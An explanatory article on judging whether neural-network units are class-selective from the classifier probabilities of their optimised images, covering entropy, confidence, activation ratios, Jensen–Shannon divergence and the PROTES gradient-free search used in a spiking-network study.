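# Measuring the class selectivity of neurons from the class probabilities of synthetic stimuli

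## Background: hidden units, optimised images and class probabilities

The class selectivity of a unit in a neural network is how well its response distinguishes one class of inputs from the others. Researchers study it mostly in image classifiers, networks that take an image and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. A common list comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

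Pospelov, Chertkov and colleagues (2024), in *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks*, computed the images that most strongly excite individual units of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The images for unit 52 in one early layer led them to call it the "pink horse" neuron. The nickname rests on a human judgement about a few pictures. One way to measure whether the unit is specialised for horses is to present thousands of labelled photographs and compare its responses to horses with its responses to everything else. Another is to pass the computed image through the classifier and check whether nearly all the probability goes to "horse". The two procedures may disagree, and both would mislead if the unit responds to something that horses share with deer, such as a brown four-legged shape on grass.

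### Units and their activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training labels give the class of each image but do not specify what any hidden unit should respond to, so what a hidden unit specialises in is an open question.

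A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Studies measure this number at different points in the unit's computation. For example, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) uses the weighted sum before the nonlinear function is applied.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. The resulting grid of responses is called a channel, and "unit" can mean either one position in the grid or the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats the two as separate targets and uses whole channels for most of its pictures. The choice affects the resulting picture, because a search that maximises a whole channel can raise the total response by repeating one pattern across the picture.

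Spiking networks model living neurons more closely and add time. A spiking unit carries a running total, its membrane potential U. At each time step part of the total leaks away and new weighted input arrives. If the total then exceeds a threshold, the unit fires, and the total drops by the threshold value at the next step:

U(t+1) = β · U(t) + input(t+1) − threshold · spike(t)

spike(t) is 1 if the unit fired at step t and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.4, the potential rises from zero to 0.40, 0.76 and then 1.08, so the unit fires at the third step. The potential then falls to 0.38, and the unit fires at every third step from then on. Over 50 time steps it fires 16 times, so its activation, the share of time steps on which it fires, is 16/50 = 0.32. Activation cannot exceed 1, so it makes sense to report a response as a percentage of the maximum possible,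 whereas many ordinary units have no maximum.

### From logits to class probabilities

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and its raw outputs are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means more evidence for that class. The softmax function converts the logits z into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

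p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the calculation runs as follows.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| Deer | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| Ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 23.80 | 1.000 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 0, −2 and −3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A probability of 84% for "horse" can therefore come from strong evidence for a horse, or from weak evidence for a horse and even weaker evidence for everything else. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximise logits rather than probabilities when they synthesise images for class units in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The probabilities also sum to one over the listed classes, so the three-class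 network would divide 100% among horse, deer and ship even for a photograph of a teapot.

### Activation maximisation

The obvious way to learn what excites a hidden unit is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many images to keep, how to combine them, or which part of an image caused the response. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) illustrate the last difficulty with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch may have caused a strong response. They add that the most informative image may not be in the dataset.

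Erhan and colleagues therefore treated the task as an optimisation problem and gave it the name activation maximisation. For a unit with activation a(x) on image x, the aim is to find

x_best = the x in S for which a(x) is largest

where S is the set of images that the search may consider. Neuroscientists call the solution the unit's most exciting image, or MEI. In practice no search can guarantee the true maximum, so an MEI is the best image that a particular method found for a particular unit in a particular space of images.

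Some limit on S is necessary. In the first layer, the activation is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant. Doubling every pixel value doubles the weighted sum, so without a limit the activation has no maximum. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the image, which is the overall magnitude of its pixel values. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best image for a first-layer unit is ρw/‖w‖, a picture of the unit's weights. There is no such formula for units in deeper layers, so the image has to be found step by step.

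The standard procedure is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random pixels and computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats until the activation stops rising:

x(t+1) = x(t) + step size · ∂a/∂x

Training a network uses the same calculus to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

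Erhan and colleagues applied this method to small networks for handwritten digits and for 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting images. Most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit could have many separate peaks. They also presented each optimised pattern to the other units and found that most patterns mainly excited the unit they were optimised for. The digit networks had not yet been trained on class labels, so Erhan and colleagues could describe the patterns but had no class probabilities for them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced optimised images for convolutional classifiers.

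### Noise, and the use of an image generator

Plain gradient ascent on deep classifiers tends to produce images that look like noise. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows one such image, generated to maximise the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier with 1,000 classes. CaffeNet classified the image as a bell pepper, although a person sees only a high-frequency pattern.

The size of the search space explains much of this. A CaffeNet input has 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 adjustable values. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and nothing in the objective keeps the search near that part. The network's design also contributes. Olah and colleagues found that convolutions which skip positions, and pooling steps which merge neighbouring responses, put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, though they do not think the phenomenon is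 fully understood. They link it to adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" after a change too slight for a person to notice.

Researchers first responded with hand-designed constraints. They maximised a(x) − R(x), the activation minus a penalty that is large for images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Some also blurred, shifted or rotated the image slightly between steps. These measures remove much of the noise, but they mainly control local texture. Images for the bell-pepper unit still showed several scattered fragments of pepper instead of one whole pepper.

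Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, moved the search out of pixel space. They used an image generator, a trained network G that turns a comparatively short vector of numbers, the latent code h, into an image. The search adjusts the code, and the generator draws the picture:

h_best = the h for which a(G(h)) − R(h) is largest

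Their generator took a code of 4,096 numbers. Its training combined reconstructing photographs from the activations of a late CaffeNet layer with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The search therefore covers only images that the generator can produce, and a small change in the code alters many pixels together. The resulting pictures have natural colours and whole objects. The drawback, which Olah and colleagues note for learned constraints in general, is that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

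### Searching without gradients

Gradient ascent requires the network's weights. Someone recording from a living neuron doesn't have them and can only show images and count spikes. In principle one could estimate the gradient by slightly changing the code one number at a time, but with 4,096 numbers a single step would take more than 4,000 presentations. Pospelov and colleagues add that noise in the measured responses spoils such estimates. Artificial spiking units pose a related problem even when the weights are known, because their output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat on either side, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere.

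Gradient-free methods need only the responses. A genetic algorithm, for example, scores a set of codes by the responses to their images, keeps the best, and forms new codes by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. Yamane and colleagues in 2008 and Carlson and colleagues in 2011 used such algorithms to choose stimuli for neurons in monkey visual cortex, within families of shapes that the experimenters defined in advance. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced those families with an image generator. Each experiment began with 40 images made from random grey textures. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the image was scored by its spike count. The next generation was the ten best codes and 30 new ones, and the process ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

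In 25 of 46 experiments in six monkeys, the strongest response to an evolved image differed significantly from the strongest response to a natural image, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those 25. The experiments used a limited number of natural images, so an untested photograph might have done as well. In a companion study on artificial units, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, Xiao and Kreiman (2019) compared evolved images with far more photographs. They ran the method on an output unit of CaffeNet for 10,000 image presentations and reached an activation of 72.42, while the best of the 1,431,167 photographs in the ImageNet dataset reached 40.55. The algorithm did poorly for most of the layers they tested when it adjusted pixels directly, without a trained generator.

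### From an image to a class

An MEI is an image that a person or a model still has to assign to a class. One unit's high activation is not enough to determine that class, because the same image may excite other units more. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues reports that maximising the output unit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to yield an image that also strongly activates the unit for "impala", a similar-looking animal.

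Some MEIs are also hard to classify by eye. Several of the images that Ponce and colleagues evolved resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others matched no clear category. Olah and colleagues show a unit in an artificial network that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. A single neuron in living visual cortex might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, according to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*.

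Researchers disagree about what evidence justifies a statement like "this unit is specialised for horses". Pospelov and colleagues pass the unit's MEI through the network and treat the most probable class, and how concentrated the probabilities are on it, as evidence of the unit's specialisation. Others hold that selectivity is a property of a unit's responses to many real images with known labels, so only such images can measure it. Still others argue that units respond to features such as textures, shapes and object parts, which are shared across classes. In their view, a class label misdescribes a unit, and learning its role requires intervening on the features or on the unit itself.

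## Entropy, confidence, activation and stability: definitions and a worked example

To judge whether a unit is specialised for a class, Pospelov and colleagues look at how evenly the class probabilities of its MEI are spread, how high the largest probability is, how strongly the unit responds, and whether repeated searches end at the same class. Each of these needs a formula, and the choices made in each formula can change a unit's score even when its images stay the same.

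### The procedure

1. Choose a unit and fix what counts as its activation.
2. Search for the unit's MEI with a stated method, space of images and number of presentations. Record the activation the MEI produces.
3. Run the readout classifier, the network whose class probabilities serve to label the image, on the MEI. Record the C class probabilities p(1), p(2), …, p(C).
4. Compute the normalised entropy, the confidence and the top class from the probabilities. Compute the activation ratio from the activation.
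5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other searches for the same unit, and compute the stability from the results.

Pospelov and colleagues use the network that contains the unit as the readout classifier. A living neuron has no class outputs attached, so its MEI would need a separate classifier.

Step 3 does not use the unit itself, so two units with the same MEI get the same entropy, confidence and top class, even if the image strongly activates one and barely activates the other. The class scores describe the image, so they describe the unit only to the extent that the image does.

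### Normalised entropy

Entropy measures how close a set of probabilities is to uniform. For C class probabilities, the unnormalised entropy is

E = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + … + p(C) log p(C)]

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. E is zero only when one class has all the probability. It reaches its largest value, log C, when every class has probability 1/C. Dividing by that maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1:

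H = E / log C

In the three-class example from the softmax calculation, the probabilities are 0.844 for horse, 0.114 for deer and 0.042 for ship. With natural logarithms, the three −p log p terms are 0.143, 0.248 and 0.133, so E = 0.524. The maximum is ln 3 = 1.099, so H = 0.524 / 1.099 = 0.48. Deer contributes more than horse, despite its much smaller probability, because −p log p is small for probabilities near 1 as well as near 0.

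H does not depend on the base of the logarithm, because changing the base multiplies both E and log C by the same constant. In base 2, the example has E = 0.756 and a maximum of 1.585, and the ratio is again 0.48. E is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2.

The formula comes from communication theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of options when all are equally likely, and adds up correctly when one choice is split into two successive ones. He proved that only E meets all three requirements, apart from a constant factor. He also divided the entropy of a message source by its maximum and used the ratio to estimate that ordinary English is about 50% redundant. Ecologists use the same ratio, called "Shannon's equitability", to describe how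 evenly a population is divided among species, according to *Diversity in Biology* (2019).

Shannon thought that the proof only made the definition plausible and that the definition's real justification lay in its consequences. Those consequences concern the coding of messages, so they give no particular reason to prefer entropy to other measures of concentration for judging whether a unit is specialised for horses.

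Normalised entropy is easier to picture when converted to an effective number of classes, exp(E), where E is the entropy in nats. If k classes share the probability equally and the rest have none, then E = ln k and exp(E) = k. For an uneven distribution, exp(E) is usually not a whole number. The horse example has exp(0.524) = 1.69 effective classes out of three. This number also equals C^H, where H is the normalised entropy.

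Some studies of selectivity use "entropy" for a different quantity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, records the share of labelled clips in each sound class that give a unit a positive activation, and computes an entropy from those shares. A low value means that the unit is active mainly for a few classes. Suppose an image unit is active for 60% of horse photographs, 60% of deer photographs and no others. Its activation rates indicate selectivity for two classes, but the readout classifier may still give its MEI a 0.98 probability of "horse", in which case the entropy of the class probabilities would indicate selectivity for only one.

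### Confidence, and where it disagrees with entropy

The confidence m is the largest of the class probabilities. It takes no account of how the other classes share the remainder, whereas entropy does. Shannon's rule for successive choices makes the relation exact. First decide between the top class and "some other class", then choose among the rivals:

E = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) + (1 − m) · E_rivals

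E_rivals is the entropy of the rivals' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. It is zero if one rival has all the remaining probability, and log(C − 1) if the rivals are equally probable.

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.75, the first two terms sum to 0.562 nats. If one other class has the remaining 0.25, the last term is zero and H = 0.562 / 2.303 = 0.24. If the other nine classes share it equally, the last term is 0.25 × ln 9 = 0.549 and H = 0.48. An even split between two classes has H = 0.30, which is between these values, although its confidence is only 0.50.

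Ranking by entropy therefore places the even split ahead of the distribution with nine weak rivals, while ranking by confidence reverses their order. Pospelov and colleagues apply a confidence cut-off of 0.75, which only the even split fails among the three distributions.

Entropy and confidence belong to one family of measures, which ecologists call Hill numbers. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = [p(1)^q + p(2)^q + … + p(C)^q]^(1/(1−q))

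At order 1 the formula is defined by its limit, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) identifies as the exponential of Shannon entropy, the effective number of classes described above. As q grows without bound, D_q approaches 1/m, the reciprocal of the confidence. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes the order as the inverse of the importance given to rare species. Order 0 counts every species present, while infinite order considers only the dominant one. Order 0 is useless for softmax outputs because every class has a nonzero probability, so the count is always C.

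| Ten-class distribution | Confidence | H | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, one rival with 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| 0.75, nine rivals sharing 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 3.04 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| Two classes with 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The ranking has already changed at order 2, so the disagreement does not depend on the extreme case of ignoring all the rivals. It comes from the weight that entropy gives to many small probabilities. Whether that weight is appropriate depends on the claim. Someone asking whether one class dominates can ignore small probabilities spread over the other nine classes, but they matter for how many classes the image resembles, which is a reason to treat an even split between horse and deer as narrower than a weak preference for horse.

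Entropy (H) and confidence constrain each other. With ten classes, any distribution with H below 0.24 has a confidence above 0.75, but a confidence of 0.75 guarantees only that H is no higher than 0.48.

### The effect of the number of classes

With ten classes, the even split has a normalised entropy of ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30. With 1,000 classes, the same split gives ln 2 / ln 1000 = 0.10, because the maximum entropy in the denominator is three times as large. The split would therefore fail a cut-off of H = 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 classifier but pass it for an ImageNet one.

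The number of classes on the list also affects how far a small remaining probability can raise the entropy. With a confidence of 0.75 and 1,000 classes, H is 0.08 if the remaining probability is all on one other class and 0.33 if it is spread evenly over the other 999. The effective number of classes is more convenient for comparing classifiers, because adding classes with negligible probability leaves it almost unchanged. The even split, for example, has two effective classes on either list.

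No conversion corrects for a class list that divides the same objects more finely. Suppose a readout classifier has 100 breeds of dog among its 1,000 classes and spreads the probability for a dog-like MEI evenly over them. The confidence is 0.01, H is 0.67 and the effective number of classes is 100. A ten-class classifier with a single "dog" class might give the same image a confidence near 1 and an entropy near 0. The scores therefore depend on the readout classifier's class list. They also depend on the scale of its logits, since multiplying all the logits by a constant changes every score here except the top class.

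### Activation ratio

A search returns an image for every unit, even one that hardly responds to anything. If a unit never fires, every image gives an activation of zero, and the search ends at an arbitrary image. If the image generator was trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, that image may well be a recognisable truck, and the classifier may give "truck" a probability of 0.99. The entropy is then low even though the unit does not respond to trucks. The audio study guards against a related problem by first excluding the 5% of units with the least activation.

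The activation ratio compares the unit's response to its MEI with a reference value:

r = a(MEI) / a_ref

An activation threshold is the smallest r at which a unit still counts. What the ratio means depends on a_ref.

One choice is the theoretical maximum, the largest output the unit can produce, which for a spiking unit is one spike per time step. Pospelov and colleagues present each image to their main network for 50 time steps, average the unit's spikes over all its feature channels, and scale the result to run from 0 to 1. Because of the averaging, a unit with four channels that fired at every step in one channel and never in the others would have 50 of a possible 200 spikes, a ratio of 0.25.

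The ratio of a unit's activation to its theoretical maximum measures how close the unit comes to saturation, but the unit may be unable to reach that maximum. The spiking unit in the earlier example, with β = 0.9 and a firing threshold of 1, fired on 32% of the time steps when given a constant input of 0.4. It needs a constant input of about 1.1 to fire on every step over a long exposure. If its weights and the preceding layer can never supply more than 0.4, no constant input will raise its ratio above 0.32, so it would fail a threshold of 0.75 on the ratio however selective it was.

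The other possible reference is the strongest response to any natural image in a stated collection. It can be used for ordinary units whose activations have no upper limit. The ratio can exceed 1. For the CaffeNet output unit that Xiao and Kreiman tested, r = 72.42 / 40.55 = 1.79. A ratio below 1 means that some natural image excites the unit more than its supposed MEI does, because the search stopped too early or its space of images left out what the unit responds to.

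A ratio to natural images thus measures how well the synthesis worked relative to the available photographs, not whether the unit's responses are large in absolute terms. If a unit barely responds to photographs, the denominator is small, and a slightly stronger response to the MEI gives a ratio above 1. The ratio also depends on the collection of photographs, because adding more can raise the denominator but never lower it.

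Neither ratio compares a unit's responses to different classes. A unit may reach 0.90 of its theoretical maximum for an image of a horse and 0.88 for an image of a truck, but r measures only the response to the MEI.

### Several MEIs for one unit

Searches that start from different points or use different algorithms may find different images for one unit. Stability is their agreement on the top class. With K MEIs it can be expressed as a share:

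s = (number of MEIs with the most common top class) / K

With three MEIs, s is 1, 2/3 or 1/3. Pospelov and colleagues use three variants of one search method and require all three images to have the same top class, so s must be 1.

Some agreement would occur by chance. If each search ended independently in one of ten equally likely classes, all three would agree for one unit in 100. The chance is higher if the image generator or the classifier is biased towards a class. For example, if half of all searches ended at "frog" regardless of the unit, all three would agree for about one unit in eight.

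It might seem that entropy could do this job without a separate measure, but the result depends on how the MEIs are combined. One can compute the entropy of each MEI's class probabilities and average the results, or average the probabilities first and compute the entropy of the average. The second quantity is the pooled entropy. Shannon showed that knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about the class, once it is known which search produced the image, therefore cannot exceed the uncertainty without that knowledge. The pooled entropy is at least as large as the mean entropy, and the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD:

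pooled E = mean E + JSD

Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces the version for several distributions to Lin in 1991 and, by a different route, to Sibson in 1969. Briët and Harremoës (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, give an equivalent formula that shows what the quantity measures. With p_i for the class probabilities of MEI i and p_avg for the average over all K,

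JSD = [D(p_1, p_avg) + … + D(p_K, p_avg)] / K

D(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)], which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The average of the K original distributions minimizes the average divergence from them. The JSD is therefore the smallest average divergence possible when a single set of class probabilities represents all of a unit's MEIs.

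The JSD also equals a mutual information, as *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows. For a unit with several MEIs, it is the information that knowing which search produced an MEI gives about the class. *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) derives an upper bound for continuous variables, and the same reasoning applies to class probabilities. The mixture's entropy can exceed the average entropy of its components by at most the entropy of the labels that identify each sample's component. For three equally weighted MEIs, the JSD is therefore at most log 3.

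Suppose three searches for one unit end at a horse, a ship and a truck. In each case the readout classifier assigns that class a probability of 0.98, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.02.

| | Horse | Ship | Truck | Each of the other seven | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEI 1 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| MEI 2 | 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| MEI 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
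| Average of the three | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.002 | 0.52 |

The mean entropy is 0.142 nats and the pooled entropy is 1.192 nats, so the JSD is 1.050 nats, which is 96% of its maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. Dividing by ln 10 gives a mean entropy of 0.06 and a JSD of 0.46, which add up to the pooled entropy of 0.52. The effective number of classes is 1.15 per image and 3.29 for the pool.

The mean entropy of 0.06 does not reflect the disagreement between the searches, because it would be the same for a unit whose three searches all ended at a horse with a probability of 0.98. The pooled entropy rises to 0.52, but it would also be 0.52 if all three searches ended at the same ambiguous picture, with a probability of 0.328 each for horse, ship and truck and 0.002 for each of the other seven classes. Pooled entropy therefore cannot distinguish searches that end at different clear images from searches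 that agree on an unclear one. The order of operations matters for confidence too, since the average of the three confidences is 0.98, while the largest probability in the averaged distribution is 0.33.

The JSD and top-class agreement both measure agreement between MEIs, but they can give different results. If two MEIs give horse 0.51 and deer 0.49, and a third gives horse 0.49 and deer 0.51, the top classes disagree and s = 2/3, although the JSD is practically zero. If one MEI gives horse 0.98 and another gives horse 0.40, with the other nine classes sharing the remainder equally in each case, the top classes agree and s = 1, but the normalised JSD is 0.10, a third of its maximum for two images. Top-class agreement is simpler to report but unstable near ties. The JSD uses all the probabilities, but a value of 0.10 isn't enough to tell whether the images have different top classes.

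### Four invented units

The following table applies all the measures to four invented single-channel spiking units, each observed for 50 time steps and read out by a ten-class classifier. Each unit has three MEIs, which for simplicity all produce the same activation. In units A, C and D, the classifier gives each MEI's top class a probability of 0.98, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.02. In unit B, it gives every MEI a probability of 0.52 for cat and 0.48 for dog.

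| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top classes of the three MEIs | horse, horse, horse | cat, cat, cat | horse, ship, truck | truck, truck, truck |
| Confidence of each MEI | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean normalised entropy | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Effective classes per MEI | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Normalised JSD | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Pooled normalised entropy | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
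| Stability | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Activation / theoretical maximum | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Activation / strongest response to a photograph | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Units A, C and D have identical confidence and mean entropy, so no cut-off on either measure can separate them. Unit B has perfect stability and the highest activation relative to the theoretical maximum, but its images are split between two classes. Its entropy of 0.30 would pass a lenient limit, but its confidence of 0.52 is well below 0.75.

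How active Unit D appears depends on the denominator. It fires on five of the 50 time steps for its MEI and on four for the best photograph. The ratio of these counts is 1.25, the highest of the four units, but only because of a single extra spike. Measured against the theoretical maximum of 50 spikes, its activation is only 0.1, which is nearly silent.

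## The view that a unit's optimised image reveals its class

Suppose a search finds the image that most excites a unit, and an accurate classifier gives "horse" nearly all the probability for that image. It is natural to conclude that the unit is specialised for horses. Pospelov and colleagues hypothesised this link in the first version of their study. They expected the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly for abstract, general images, and to give one class a high probability when the optimised image contains that class's pattern. The inference depends on the search coming close to the unit's true maximum and on the classifier being as reliable on synthetic images as on photographs. It also assumes that the strongest stimulus is a guide to everything else the unit responds to.

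One advantage of this approach is that a search can find images outside any dataset. A dataset without pink horses, for example, would not reveal that unit 52 responds to pink as well as to horses. The approach also needs no labelled images beyond those used to train the classifier, because the classifier assigns classes to the new images.

Automatic labelling also makes large numbers of units manageable. Three searches for each of 576 units produce 1,728 images, and repeating the searches at several stages of training multiplies that number. Sorting so many by eye would be tedious. Automatic labelling saves work compared with human inspection, but not compared with using labelled photographs, because one pass through 10,000 photographs records the responses of every unit in an artificial network, while each search covers only one unit.

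The trade-off is different for living neurons because recording time is scarce. A neuron needs a minimum time to respond to each image, so the number of presentations largely determines the length of a session. The longest experiments by Ponce and colleagues used 10,000 presentations. Pospelov and colleagues argue that faster searches would put less stress on each animal and require fewer animals. They presented their method to neuroscientists for this use at the FENS Forum in 2024, and they hope to extend it to sounds and smells, which may matter more to animals than to people.

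The search algorithm can greatly affect the result. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, compared genetic algorithms with covariance matrix adaptation (CMA), which samples new codes from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts the distribution's shape as results come in. CMA reached maximal activations 66% higher than the genetic algorithms did in artificial networks and 44% higher in living neurons. An MEI from a weaker algorithm may therefore produce an activation well below the unit's maximum.

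### The network and the image generators

Pospelov and colleagues released a preprint in December 2023 and a revision in June 2024. In the revision, they added the composite criterion, under which a unit counts as selective only if it passes several thresholds at once. They also added an analysis of how units change during training. The study appeared in the journal *Neurocomputing* in February 2025.

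Their main network was a spiking version of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip some layers. Its spiking units kept 90% of their membrane potential from one time step to the next. The group showed the network each image, unchanged, for 50 time steps, up from 20 in the first version of the study. The network classified CIFAR-10 images with 86% accuracy. A simpler spiking network from the group's preliminary work had reached 72%.

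The group trained the network for 1,000 epochs and saved it after each one. They took 64 units from each of nine spiking layers, evenly spaced between input and output, for a total of 576.

The image generator was an SN-GAN, a generative adversarial network trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input. It was also trained on CIFAR-10. Its latent code has 128 numbers, and the group restricted each to 64 possible values so that they could search the codes as entries in a very large table.

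Pospelov and colleagues also tried a VQ-VAE, a generator that builds images from a fixed dictionary of learned vectors. Its images produced weaker activations than those of the SN-GAN, by about 50% in early layers and 5% in deep ones. Outside the early layers, many of its MEIs had no visible structure, although they excited their units well above chance. Pospelov and colleagues nevertheless report that the distributions of specialisation look the same with either generator. This would suggest that the findings are robust, but if the similarity extends to the entropy results, the classifier must have confidently labelled images in which people can see no structure.

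### What the study counts as a neuron

Pospelov and colleagues average a neuron's activity over feature channels in their methods but sum its spikes across channels in the selectivity criterion. The two descriptions are compatible because dividing the sum by its maximum gives the same ratio as averaging the channels' firing rates. Once the channels are pooled, it is harder to tell what counts as a single neuron.

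Pooling over a convolutional layer's channels leaves only the positions, so unit 52, read literally, is a location in the grid, and its activity is the combined spiking of every channel there. In a layer with 64 channels, each channel can fire at most 50 spikes over 50 time steps, so the maximum is 3,200. Reaching 75% of that, or 2,400 spikes, would require at least 48 of the channels to fire. Such a unit measures the overall activity at a location across many different features.

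Alternatively, each unit may be one channel, with its spikes pooled over positions. The number of units fits this, since the early layers of a standard ResNet18 have 64 channels. Different searches also often found almost the same whole picture for early units, whereas a single position near the input usually depends on only a small patch and would leave the rest of the image free to vary. Neither clue is decisive. The generator links distant parts of an image, so constraining one patch affects the others. If units are channels, a unit can reach 75% of its maximum only by firing in at least three-quarters of its positions, which favours images that repeat a pattern over most of the picture.

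The preprint's wording leaves it unclear whether a "horse neuron" in its results is a location where most channels respond to a certain horse picture or a channel that responds to that picture nearly everywhere.

### How PROTES searches for an MEI

The group searched for MEIs with PROTES (Probabilistic Optimization with Tensor Sampling). Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues introduced it in *PROTES* (2023) as a general method for problems where one can evaluate a candidate but has no gradient. Two of them, Chertkov and Oseledets, also worked on the study of spiking units.

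PROTES maintains a probability for every possible code and gradually moves probability towards codes whose images excite the unit. With 128 numbers and 64 values for each, there are 64^128 codes, or about 10^231, so no computer could list the probabilities one by one. A tensor train stores them indirectly. For each place i in the code and each value n it can take, the train holds a small matrix G_i[n]. The probability of a code is proportional to a product of these matrices, one for each place:

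P(n_1, n_2, …, n_128) ∝ G_1[n_1] · G_2[n_2] · … · G_128[n_128]

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. The width of the matrices is the rank, R. At rank 1 every matrix is a number, and the value chosen at one place has no effect on the others. Higher ranks can represent dependence between places. For example, a code of two binary digits can have rows G_1[0] = (1, 0) and G_1[1] = (0, 1), with G_2[0] and G_2[1] as columns with the same entries. The product is 1 for the codes 00 and 11, and 0 for 01 and 10, so the two digits always match. A rank-1 train cannot do this, because if it gives nonzero values to both 00 and 11, it also gives nonzero values to 01 and 10.

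Batsheva and colleagues used rank 5 in their experiments. At that rank, a train for 128 places with 64 values each has 202,240 entries, which an ordinary computer handles easily.

The search for one unit's MEI goes as follows:

1. Fill the matrices with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Draw K codes from the distribution. The algorithm draws the first number in a code, then the second given the first, and continues to the end. Each draw requires a sum over all the ways to complete the code, but the product form lets the algorithm sum the matrices at each remaining place separately.
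3. Turn each code into an image with the generator, show it to the network and record the unit's activation.
4. Keep the k codes with the highest activations and discard the rest.
5. Adjust the matrices by gradient ascent to raise the sum of log P over the k codes.
6. Return to step 2 until the allowed number of presentations runs out. The MEI is the image with the highest activation found at any point.

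The only gradient used in step 5 is that of log P with respect to the matrix entries, which the algorithm can compute exactly. The algorithm needs only K activations from the network, and the update depends only on which of them are highest. Jumps in a spiking unit's activation therefore cause no difficulty, and rescaling the activations does not change the update if the order of the images stays the same.

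Batsheva and colleagues call the method empirical, but they connect it to REINFORCE, a standard technique for raising an expected reward by sampling. If F(x) is the reward for code x, REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the expected reward from M samples:

gradient ≈ [F(x_1) · ∇log P(x_1) + … + F(x_M) · ∇log P(x_M)] / M

If F is close to 1 for codes within a small margin of the best and close to 0 for all others, only the best codes contribute to the sum. PROTES replaces the margin with a fixed number of best codes, k, which gives step 5.

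*Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) compares PROTES with a related method that trains on a growing bank of solutions. PROTES selects only from its most recent batch, so when k = 1, the best code in a poor batch shifts the distribution even if earlier batches contained better codes.

Pospelov and colleagues used three variants, two of which quantise the code by replacing each place with several that take fewer values. In the binary form described in the 2023 version, each place with 64 values becomes six binary places, giving the code 768 places. At rank 5 the train has only 38,320 entries.

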